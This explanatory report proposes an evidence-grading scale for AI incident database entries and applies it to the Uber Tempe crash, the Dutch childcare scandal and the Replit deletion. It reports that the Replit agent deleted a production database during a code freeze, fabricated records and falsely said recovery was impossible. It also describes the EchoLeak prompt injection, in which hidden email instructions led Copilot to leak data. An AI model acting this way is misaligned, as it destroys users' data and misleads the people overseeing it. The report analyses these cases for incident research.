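On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post saying that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. This admission goes against the company's interest, and it describes a mechanism that fits a user who talks to ChatGPT for months. It supports the claim that such a system can respond dangerously to a suicidal person, but it doesn't establish how often a dangerous response leads to a death, or whether one led to Adam's.

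Mengesha and colleagues' search for cases of chatbots and self-harm has the same limit, because they looked at how the chatbots behaved and not at how many deaths followed. To estimate a relative risk, researchers would need outcomes for similar people who received better answers. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a worse chatbot, but a company that introduces a safeguard to some users before others could compare how often the two groups contact a helpline.

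### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

AI agents act through other software, and the link between an agent's action and the damage is often clear. It is harder to explain why the agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the possible explanations into three groups, borrowing from how investigators study human error in aviation.

- *System factors* are choices in the agent's design and training. Examples are poor training data, a badly written system prompt, or a fault in the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
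- *Contextual factors* belong to the situation, such as an ambiguous instruction, a malicious web page, or more access to a user's files than the task required.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out something. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume a humanlike mind.

One incident usually has causes from more than one group. Suppose a programming agent is adding card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code that handles part of the job, miss the requirement to charge subscribers every month, choose an insecure form for card details, or write the right form but fail to handle errors. The customer would see a broken payment page in each case, but each failure would need a different repair.

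Investigators need three kinds of information to tell such causes apart.

| Information | What it includes | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | All three groups of causes |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, records of changes, the exact version and settings, and access to rerun the system | Mainly system factors, and the others if investigators can rerun the incident |
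| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, what they allowed, what they returned and which errors occurred | Contextual factors |

The public databases lack all three, partly because the most useful records are often private or commercially sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that ordinary incident reports include what can be shared safely, such as the system's exact version and settings, a description of its tools and a redacted log. Developers would keep the full logs and change records and give them to investigators on request.

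The EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft's Copilot shows why this missing information matters. The public account establishes that Copilot's filters caught neither the instructions hidden in an email nor the leak. It doesn't establish whether Copilot misidentified the attacker's instructions as the user's, or correctly identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. Marking more clearly where each instruction came from would fix the first fault but might not fix the second. To find out which fault occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's written reasoning and output, and the record of changes to its defences.

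Missing records can make different failures look alike, as with the Autopilot crashes in Incident 711. The same paper cites two accidents involving one model of self-driving vehicle, one after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. An editor could correctly conclude that the vehicle's software contributed to both without knowing what to change.

A court can order a company to produce logs and internal documents that database editors can't obtain themselves. If the court makes this evidence public in the ChatGPT cases, editors may later be able to support a much more precise causal claim.

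## An evidence scale for incident entries

Source type, independence, reproduction and causation all affect how far an editor should believe a claim. A grading scale has to combine them so that a second person can follow the reasoning and reach much the same grade. The scale below was adapted for this reference from rules in medicine and the incident databases. No database has adopted it, and nobody has tested it yet.

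The editor gives each of an entry's four claims one of five labels.

- *High:* new evidence is unlikely to overturn the claim.
- *Moderate:* the claim is probably true, but a record or account that nobody has produced yet could change that.
- *Low:* the evidence gives some reason to believe the claim, but the claim could easily be wrong.
- *Very low:* the evidence gives almost no reason to believe the claim, or counts against it. If it counts against the claim, the editor adds "contradicted".
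- *Unassessable:* there is too little information to grade the claim.

The names of the four levels come from GRADE, and "unassessable" comes from the WHO-UMC system. If a lawsuit or investigation may soon supply the missing information, the editor can add "pending", which corresponds to WHO-UMC's "conditional" category.

### From starting level to grade

The editor first writes out each claim in full, including the extent of the harm, because evidence that supports a modest claim may be too weak for a more ambitious one. The editor then finds the best source for that claim and looks up the starting level for that source. The AIID precedents in the table are rules from Atherton and McGregor's guide.

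| Best evidence for the claim | Starting level | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| An official investigation or court finding that decided this point with access to the records | High | GRADE starts randomised trials, the strongest design, at high. AIID editors state a formal finding directly. |
| Preserved logs, or an admission against interest | Moderate | The Naranjo scale gives a point for objective evidence. AIID editors state an admitted event directly. |
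| Journalism with its own sourcing | Moderate if the reporters saw records or interviewed people with access, otherwise low | AIID editors rank independent, clearly sourced reports second. |
| An untested complaint, or one first-hand account | Low | GRADE starts studies without randomisation at low. AIID editors write "allegedly". |
| An anonymous or derivative report | Very low | AIID editors avoid rewrites that add no reporting. |

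If a derivative report names a source that the editor can reach, the editor grades that source instead. A claim that no report addresses has no starting level and is unassessable.

The editor next moves the grade down or up, normally by one level for each reason that applies.

| Reason | Change | Claims it mostly affects | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only origin has an interest in the claim | Down | Whichever claim the interest favours | GRADE's risk of bias |
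| Nobody has identified the system | Down | AI involvement | Murad and colleagues' question on exposure |
| Records that would settle the claim are missing | Down | Any | WHO-UMC's "possible", which allows for missing information |
| Another cause could plausibly explain the harm | Down | AI contribution | Naranjo's question on other causes |
| Accounts conflict | Down | Any | GRADE's inconsistency, and the AIID's rule on conflicting reports |
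| A separate origin supports the claim | Up | Any | Bradford Hill's consistency, and "confirmed by other sources" in the Admiralty code |
| Somebody reproduced the behaviour on the same version | Up | AI involvement and contribution | Rechallenge |

Three limits apply to these changes. The editor doesn't count the same weakness twice. A user's post already starts at low because it is one person's account, so it drops further only if that person has a concrete interest, such as a pending lawsuit. Reproduction alone can't raise a claim to high, because it shows what a system can do, not what it did in the incident. The grade for AI contribution can't exceed the lowest of the grades for the event, the AI involvement and the harm, because the contribution depends on all three.

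As in GRADE, the editor writes down the reason for every step.

### Why the weakest claim sets the grade

Different uses of an incident entry depend on different claims. An engineer may need only the event and the AI involvement, while an insurer estimating losses needs all four claims. An entry's grade for a given use is the lowest grade among the claims that the use depends on. GRADE has a similar rule for treatment recommendations, where the overall certainty is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

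Averaging grades misleads just as averaging probabilities does. Suppose an editor scores high as 4, moderate as 3, low as 2 and very low as 1. An entry with three high grades and a very low grade for AI contribution averages 3.25, while an entry with four moderate grades averages 3. Going by the averages, the insurer would prefer the first entry, although there is almost no reason to think AI contributed to the loss it describes. Under the weakest-claim rule, the first entry is graded very low for this purpose and the second moderate.

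The lowest grade is only an upper limit on the strength of evidence for the whole entry, because four uncertain claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Readers therefore need to see all four grades, not just the lowest.

### Three entries graded

The table applies the scale to three well-known incidents. The Replit deletion has two rows because its grade depends on how an entry describes the harm.

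| Entry | Event | AI involvement | Harm | AI contribution | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | High | High | High | High | High |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal | High | Moderate | High | Low | Low |
| Replit deletion, described as a temporary loss | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Replit deletion, described as a permanent loss | Moderate | Moderate | Very low (contradicted) | Very low (contradicted) | Very low |

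#### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

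The car's log shows that the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would keep crossing. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

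The event, the software's involvement and the death all start at high, and nothing lowers them. Uber supplied the log, but investigators found its data on the car's movements consistent with separate recordings by Volvo's equipment. Volvo's equipment didn't record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the log comes only from Uber, an interested party. Since it exposes faults in Uber's own design, there is little reason to lower the grade for it.

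The software's contribution is harder to grade. The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and attributed that failure to her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, but not the software itself. In a separate finding, however, the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk from the software's limitations, which included failing to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

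The operator's distraction doesn't lower the grade because it can't explain the death on its own. The software was driving, and the harm required both failures. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Two simulations suggest that better software would have avoided her too. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

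Neither simulation counts as a reproduction, because neither used the software that was driving. Both companies also had an interest in the results, and Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors. The simulations are still useful estimates of what would otherwise have happened, and they agree with the log. The claim that the software contributed therefore stays at high, though the claim that it was the main cause would get a much lower grade.

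The case also shows why a preserved recording starts with a grade of only moderate. In the video from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before the collision, and someone who saw only the video might conclude that no driver could have reacted. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in pedestrian when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact.

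#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had done families an "unprecedented injustice". The wrongful accusations and the resulting debts both get a high grade. Other harms need separate grades. For example, to support a claim that a child went into foster care because of the accusations, an editor would need to know why officials removed the child.

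Earlier in 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority had found that the tax authority broke the law by using applicants' nationality in a model that scored applications for risk. The use of the model is an official finding, so the grade for AI involvement starts at high. However, the AIID's entry covers the whole affair, including early accusations that may predate the model. The missing records lower the grade to moderate.

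The official findings don't establish which families would have escaped accusation without the model. The best evidence of the model's contribution comes from journalists and researchers who saw documents about it, and that evidence starts at moderate. However, officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and demanded full repayment for small errors under a strict reading of the law. Both practices could ruin a family without an algorithm, and this plausible alternative cause lowers the grade to low. The alternative is so hard to rule out because individual records are missing, so lowering the grade again for missing records would count the same gap twice.

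The model scored thousands of people partly by nationality, so it is fair to object that it almost certainly led to some of the accusations. The claim that it contributed to *some* of them would stay at moderate. But the AIID's title makes a larger claim, that families were accused "due to" the algorithm.

#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the deleted data at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

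The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has five reports, but they add little independent support. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), for example, relied on Lemkin's posts, and the publication had received no comment from Replit. On this evidence alone, the event and the AI involvement would both be graded low.

Entries on the Replit database deletion rise to moderate because the company's chief executive admitted it. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Amjad Masad wrote that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and that this was unacceptable. Replit runs the servers and had strong reason to deny the deletion if it could.

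Both claims stay below high even though Lemkin and Replit agree, because a high grade requires separate origins and Masad's statement begins by saying that the company had seen Lemkin's post. NDTV quotes him promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so he may have made the admission before anyone had examined the logs thoroughly. The postmortem doesn't appear to be public, but if Replit published it and the logs confirmed the deletion, both grades would become high.

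The admission also covers less than the headlines do. Masad acknowledged users' frustration about code freezes, but he didn't say that the agent had broken one. That detail comes from Lemkin's account, as does the report that the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so both get a low grade. The agent's own messages, including one in which it said it had "panicked", are weak evidence about why it deleted the data. In another message, it wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the database.

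That false message matters most for grading the harm. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback, which restores an earlier version, had worked. The post weakened his own complaint, so it counts as an admission against interest and supports a moderate grade for a temporary loss. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still refers to "permanent data loss". Lemkin, who owned the data, contradicts this, so the claim of permanent loss gets a very low grade. The AIID's description is closer to the facts because it mentions "significant data loss" but also states that the agent's false claim delayed recovery.

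Lemkin had been working on a system that didn't cleanly separate the live database from the one used for development. This helps explain how the agent could delete live data, but the agent's action was still a cause. The evidence that the agent contributed to the temporary loss is therefore also graded moderate. Testing the agent now couldn't raise the grade, because Replit's *Production databases* states that the agent can no longer modify a live database.

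### Testing whether graders agree

To test whether the scale produces consistent results, two people have to grade the same entries without seeing each other's answers. A second reviewer checked all 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, but could see the first person's labels. A reviewer who sees a label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic.

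The usual statistic is kappa, which the drug-safety researchers also used. Cohen's version, for two graders, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders label the same 100 claims, and each labels 60 of them "low" and ten with each of the other four labels. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on "low" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the claims and on each of the other labels for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 36% + 4 × 1% = 40%. If the graders actually agree on 70% of the claims, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

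Raw percentage agreement can be misleading when one label dominates. If each grader labels 90% of claims "low" and 2.5% with each of the other four labels, chance agreement is about 81%. Graders who agree on 85% of these claims have a kappa of only 0.2. The test sample should therefore include many claims at every level, even though most real entries may fall near the bottom.

Ordinary kappa also counts a disagreement between high and moderate as heavily as one between high and very low. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when grades are close, which suits the four ordered levels. "Unassessable" isn't one of those levels, so the testers would have to examine separately how often graders agree that a claim can't be graded. They should also calculate kappa for each of the four claims, because strong agreement on whether events happened could hide weak agreement on causes in a combined figure.

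#### What the CSET annotators found

The closest precedent is CSET's harm taxonomy for the AIID. Two annotators classified each incident independently, others reviewed their work, and the team checked a random selection before publication. According to Paeth and colleagues, the team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions about the setting of each incident to focus the annotators on the essential details. The annotators then disagreed less, but some disagreement remained, partly because they had different cultural and personal experience.

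A trial of the evidence scale would probably go the same way. If the graders still disagreed about a rule after several rounds of practice and discussion, the database could publish both grades. A reader learns more from "low or moderate, depending on whether the post counts as an admission" than from a compromise that hides the dispute.

CSET's labels also show why graders need a separate category for missing information. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, which displays labels for about 100 incidents, annotators recorded that harm occurred in 41 cases and was narrowly avoided in 15, and they couldn't tell in the other 44. If they had been forced to choose, those 44 labels would have been guesses. The field on deaths, however, defines "false" as no evidence that anyone died, so a report that didn't mention deaths gets the same label as a report that ruled them out.

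#### Comparing grades with later findings

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. To test accuracy, researchers could collect entries as they stood a month after each incident, ask people who don't know the outcome to grade them, and compare the grades with what investigators or courts later established. If the scale works, the share of claims confirmed by later findings should be higher for those graded low than for those graded very low, and higher still for those graded moderate.

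The Tempe crash provides one such comparison. An interim NTSB document included the operator's statement that neither of her phones had been in use until she called emergency services after the crash. Her statement would start at low on the scale because it is one person's account, and drop to very low because she had an obvious interest in denying phone use. The final report found that her streaming account had played a television show throughout the drive. The low grade was right in this case, but one success is little evidence that the scale works in general.

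A proper comparison would need many claims. Suppose later findings confirm 85% of moderate claims and 60% of low ones, with 50 claims at each level. The gap is 25 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 42, so researchers could conclude that moderate claims were confirmed more often but could not estimate the difference precisely.

Official findings are also an imperfect standard. They exist mostly for incidents that officials chose to investigate, they seldom address all four claims, and many lawsuits end in settlements without any findings. Researchers would have to leave out any grade that already relied on the finding in question, because otherwise they would be checking the grade against its own evidence.

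#### Language models as graders

Grading four claims by hand in each of more than 1,600 AIID entries would take a great deal of time. Software from Arcola AI already rates severity for MIT's tracker, but the tracker's early ratings differed from a human's in about a fifth of spot checks.

A model could do much of the routine work in evidence grading. It could find the sentence in each report that supports a claim, list the sources the writer credits, flag passages that several articles share and propose a starting level. A person could check each step quickly against the text. Atherton and McGregor already require editors to open the source before they rely on any quotation, date or citation an AI system supplies.

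The final grade is riskier to automate. Models tend to fill gaps with reasonable guesses, as GPT-5.2 did when it inferred the timing of drug reactions, but a grader has to leave gaps visible. For example, a grader who relied on the OECD's reference to "permanent data loss" would be assessing a harm that the user himself had ruled out.

When researchers test a model, its training data may include the outcome of the Tempe crash investigation, so it could appear to predict findings that it is only repeating. Researchers can avoid this by using incidents that happened after the model's training ended. They also can't treat ten runs of one model as ten independent graders. The runs share the same biases, so they would probably agree with one another more than people do, which would inflate kappa.

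### Changing a grade after a correction

New information can strengthen, weaken or reverse an entry. Under the AIID's rules, editors revise or remove an entry when later reporting undermines its core, such as when a forensic report turns out to be forged or a finding that a video is a deepfake is disputed. Atherton and McGregor add that editors can stop adding reports until the question is settled, and should not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it.

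Editors can use grades to apply this rule if they distinguish between a withdrawal and a denial. When a source withdraws a claim, every report that relied on that source loses its support. The claim becomes "very low (contradicted)" if the source now says it was false, as Colonel Hamilton did about the drone that "killed" its operator. If the source says only that it can no longer stand behind the claim, and no other evidence exists, the claim is unassessable. A denial by an accused company is a conflicting account from an interested party, and it lowers the grade by at most one level unless the company produces records.

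An entry's grade shouldn't change when a case settles without an admission, because the settlement adds no evidence about what happened. A company's announcement that it has fixed a fault shouldn't lower the grade either, since it doesn't make the original incident less likely and may amount to an admission that the fault existed.

The Replit deletion shows how quickly grades can move, and that two claims in one entry can move in opposite directions.

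| Date in July 2025 | New evidence | The agent deleted the data | The loss was permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Lemkin reports the deletion | Low | Low |
| 19 | Lemkin reports that the rollback worked | Low | Very low (contradicted) |
| 20 | Masad admits the deletion | Moderate | Very low (contradicted) |

Editors should keep the old grades, with their dates and reasons, instead of overwriting them. The AIID's optional editor's note already has room for later corrections and reversals. A dated history lets a researcher who downloaded the database on 18 July explain why their results differ from those of someone who downloaded it a week later. Researchers would also need the early grades to compare the scale with later findings.

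## How evidence grades change the ranking of risks

Policymakers, companies and insurers mostly use incident databases by counting entries, which gives a proven harm and an unsupported accusation the same weight. Grades can change which risk ranks highest, but the result depends heavily on how analysts use the grades.

### How analysts use incident counts now

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses counts to show that reported incidents are rising sharply. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. In the OECD's monitor (AIM), the monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

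The OECD describes the trend less dramatically. In a 2026 conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, it acknowledges that incidents in its monitor, AIM, are increasing but puts them at a stable share of all AI-related news events. On the monitor's page, it says the share has fallen. These statements may cover different periods, and the share can fall while the number of incidents grows. If a monitor records 20 incidents among 100 AI events in one month and 30 among 200 a year later, incidents have risen by half but their share has dropped from 20% to 15%.

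Dividing incidents by the number of AI events helps correct for the media's growing interest in AI, but not for people's growing use of it. A month with several popular product launches would have a lower share of incidents even if the products were no safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has the same limitation when it classes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. None of these figures accounts for the strength of the evidence behind each incident.

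Allmendinger and colleagues used incidents to check what companies tell their investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The team sorted incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had disclosed the relevant type before the incident or soon afterwards. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed it at either time. Companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as false answers from a chatbot, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

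Grading the incidents would probably not remove that contrast. The 2% is four of 169 incidents. For the share to reach 67%, grading would have to exclude 163 of the 169 for weak evidence and keep all four that companies had disclosed. The overall undisclosed share of 50% is less secure, because it would fall to 41% if the 300 incidents with the weakest evidence all involved undisclosed risks and were left out.

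Insurers want to know whether AI is becoming safer for a given amount of use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines four series into an incident index: AIID incidents, lawsuits over generative AI, and misuse disclosures, such as banned accounts, by OpenAI and by Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2025 the index rose 3.8-fold while a similar index of usage rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

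Leaving out the AIID raises the growth in incidents to 5.9-fold, and leaving out OpenAI's series lowers it to 2.5-fold. Incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 combinations the team tried with one or two series left out. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and its incident index rose 146-fold because the companies' series had so little data for 2023.

Trout and colleagues call the validity of their index weak because it mixes harms that occurred, misuse that companies stopped and accusations that no court has tested. Grading each claim separately would help to distinguish these. A company's log can be good evidence that someone tried to misuse a model, even though the attempt harmed nobody. A new lawsuit may concern a well-documented injury but offer little evidence that AI contributed to it. With separate grades, an insurer could build one index of attempted misuse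 and another of harms that AI probably caused.

### Excluding, weighting or separating weak entries

An analyst with graded entries can exclude the weak ones, give them less weight, or report each grade separately. Suppose a database has 60 entries in which a chatbot allegedly worsened a user's delusions, all with a low grade for the evidence that the chatbot contributed. It also has 25 entries about lawyers who filed false citations from a chatbot, all with a high grade for that evidence. These numbers and the weights below are invented.

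| Method | Delusions | False citations | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every entry | 60 | 25 | Delusions |
| Exclude low grades | 0 | 25 | False citations |
| Weight low at 0.40 and high at 0.95 | 24 | 23.75 | Delusions |
| Weight low at 0.39 and high at 0.95 | 23.4 | 23.75 | False citations |
| Report by grade | 60 low | 25 high | No single ranking |

#### Excluding

Excluding weak entries is simple and works well for uses that need dependable cases, such as training safety engineers. But it is too crude for ranking risks, because it leaves no entries about delusions, and a reader could take that to mean chatbots never worsen delusions.

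Analysts can lose less data by excluding an entry only from the counts that need the information it lacks. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* does this in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children, which it uses to set priorities for prevention. In 112 of them, the reports didn't support any category of harm to an individual child, so the researchers left these incidents out of the count of individual harms but kept them in the count of failure types.

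Even excluding only harms that haven't happened yet can change how sectors rank. Ledford searched AIM in August 2024 for US entries that affected workers and found that 35% were marked as future threats. The share was 69% in healthcare and 24% in education and training. If each of these two sectors had 100 entries, the exclusion would leave 31 for healthcare and 76 for education and training.

#### Weighting

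Weighting entries by evidence grade keeps every entry, but the ranking can depend on a difference in weights that nobody could justify. Delusions rank first if the weight for a low grade is above about 0.396 (23.75 ÷ 60), and otherwise false citations do.

A weight has a clear meaning if it equals the share of claims at that grade that turn out to be true. The weighted count is then the expected number of true entries. Researchers could estimate this share roughly by comparing old grades with later findings. If later findings confirmed 20 of 50 claims graded low, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 54%, and the weighted count for delusions could range from 16 to 32. To distinguish 0.40 from 0.396, researchers would need more than 50,000 claims with known outcomes, far more than the number of entries in the databases.

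Weighted counts also don't show whether entries are likely to be true or false together. The 60 accusations about delusions all depend on a chatbot being able to make a delusion worse. If it can't, all 60 are wrong, and if it often does, most of them may be right. The expected number of correct accusations, 24, could therefore be one of the less likely outcomes.

#### Reporting by grade

An analyst who reports 60 low-grade entries and 25 high-grade ones separately doesn't have to choose weights, and readers can apply their own. The table is longer, though, with smaller numbers, and often no single risk ranks first.

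If one risk has more entries graded high than another, more graded moderate or better, more graded low or better, and more in total, it ranks higher under any weights that get smaller as the evidence gets weaker. If the order does depend on the weights, the analyst can publish the point at which it changes. In this example, delusions rank first only if more than 39.6% of the low-grade claims are true, assuming that 95% of the high-grade claims are. Readers can dispute that condition much more easily than a score of 24. For published statistics, reporting by grade is therefore the best of the three methods.

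### How two harms became 110,025

A few entries can dominate a trend if analysts add up the harms within each entry. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they searched for cases of chatbots and self-harm. They define each question by its subject, opportunity for harm, risk event and timeframe, a format they call SORT. In this search, the risk event was a harmful answer to a US user who sought support, and the timeframe was a calendar year.

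The total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025 because a language model estimated a range of harms for each matching entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

Three of the twelve matches for 2025 are composite narratives, which describe many events at once. One is a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. Another is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The third is an assessment of chatbot characters that seem designed to promote harms such as suicide. The last two entries together account for almost the whole jump, although Mengesha and colleagues don't say how much each contributed.

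OpenAI's statement covers users who may be at risk, regardless of how ChatGPT answered them. The assessment of characters counts chatbots, and one character may have had thousands of harmful conversations or none. Neither entry therefore counts harmful conversations. Grading the claims separately would have shown this.

Individual cases rose only from two to six, and a single lawsuit or news investigation could have produced much of that increase.

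#### Evidence tiers and the decision to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues' main estimate doesn't depend on these entries. They rank the evidence for harm and for exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in four tiers:

1. *Direct measurement* from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. *Combined proxies*, where no single source is complete. Incident databases supply a minimum for the number of harms.
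3. *Expert judgement*, where experts give a plausible range because public figures can't support even a rough estimate.
4. *Abstention*, if the experts can't agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom.

The result gets the confidence level of the less certain of the two estimates, much as an entry gets the grade of its weakest claim. Abstaining also counts as a finding. For example, the team abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms because nobody knows how many attacks there were.

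Under a separate rule, the software that searches the databases does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. The AIID search found only two for 2024, so the jump shouldn't count as a trend under this rule. The paper still cites the database figures as pointing in the same direction as its main estimate. The 100-fold limit wouldn't have been triggered, because 110,025 is only about 11 times 10,014.

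For the main estimate, the team combined figures on weekly users, web traffic and OpenAI's own measurements, which belongs in the second tier.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms assessed from AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
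| Estimated conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

By this estimate, the total number of harmful answers grew, but their share of the conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". They allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, and gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%. They gave 10% to "escalating", in which each conversation also becomes more dangerous, and 32% to "unclassifiable".

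The direction of the trend is more reliable than the absolute numbers. OpenAI measured its rates of undesirable answers on conversations it described as challenging, so applying those rates to every conversation about self-harm may greatly exaggerate the number of harmful answers. If the exaggeration was similar in both years, it wouldn't affect the trend much.

### When to act on weak evidence

Drug regulators often act without strong evidence. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson reviewed medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. In about 70% of cases, the supporting evidence was anecdotal reports. The median delay between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. The review can't show how often anecdotal reports are right, because it includes only withdrawn drugs.

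European law also accepts uncertain evidence about causes if the required response is modest. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of reporting. A report costs far less than a recall, and it lets an authority ask for the missing evidence.

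The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the date when providers must start reporting may depend on the type of system.

False alarms also harm people. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it after plaintiffs sued, claiming it caused birth defects. Later research didn't support the claim, and US regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. American women went 30 years without a treatment that was probably safe. Similarly, a regulator who banned chatbots from discussing mental health because of a few unproven cases might take help away from people who benefit from it.

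The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes the model's error as ordinary and attributes the severity of the incident to the response procedure, which had no step for a person to confirm the alert. The alert justified checking the bag but not sending armed officers.

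#### A rule that combines severity and grade

Suppose regulators suspect that a system is causing harm. Restricting it would cost $50 million whether or not they are right, and would prevent $100 million of harm if they are. On average, the restriction is worthwhile only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. In general, the required probability is the cost of the response divided by the harm it would prevent if the suspicion were correct.

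A warning to users would cost $1 million and prevent $20 million of harm if the claim is correct, so it is worth issuing if the claim has more than a 5% chance of being correct. The regulators could also spend $2 million on an investigation and restrict the system only if the claim proved correct, but $10 million of the harm would happen during the investigation.

| Response | Average net benefit if the claim is 40% likely | If it is 95% likely |
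|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0.40 × 100 − 50 = −$10 million | $45 million |
| Warn users | 0.40 × 20 − 1 = $7 million | $18 million |
| Investigate, and restrict if the claim is true | 0.40 × (90 − 50) − 2 = $14 million | $36 million |

Restricting the system at once is the best choice if the evidence is strong but the worst if it is weak, in which case investigating first is best. If the investigation took so long that half the harm had already happened, restricting the system would no longer be worthwhile, and the warning would be the best option. The regulators could also issue the warning before investigating.

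The figures are invented, but they illustrate a general rule. A severe harm calls for action if the evidence is strong, and for further investigation or cheap, reversible precautions if it is weak. Minor harms seldom justify an expensive response, however good the evidence is. If the harm in the example were a tenth as large, the restriction would cost $50 million to prevent at most $10 million in harm.

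The death in Tempe shows how a reversible precaution can work. Uber stopped its road tests immediately, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test eight days after the crash. The NTSB didn't finish its report for another 20 months. If the investigators had cleared the software, the state could have restored the permission. The AIID entry on the surgical navigation system and the stroke calls for a different precaution, because its causal claim is weak but the harm is severe. A hospital could preserve the system's logs and ask surgeons to double-check the displayed position, without giving up a tool that may help other patients.

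Multiplying severity by an evidence weight would obscure this choice, because a severe harm with weak evidence can get the same score as a moderate harm with strong evidence. An investigation would be useful mainly for the severe harm.

### Harms that nobody has investigated

Harms that nobody investigates tend to get lower grades, so critics can fairly object that grading favours people with lawyers or press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. None of the residents can afford to sue, no journalist reports the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. If a resident did get the story into a database, the entry might rest on a single account and receive a low grade.

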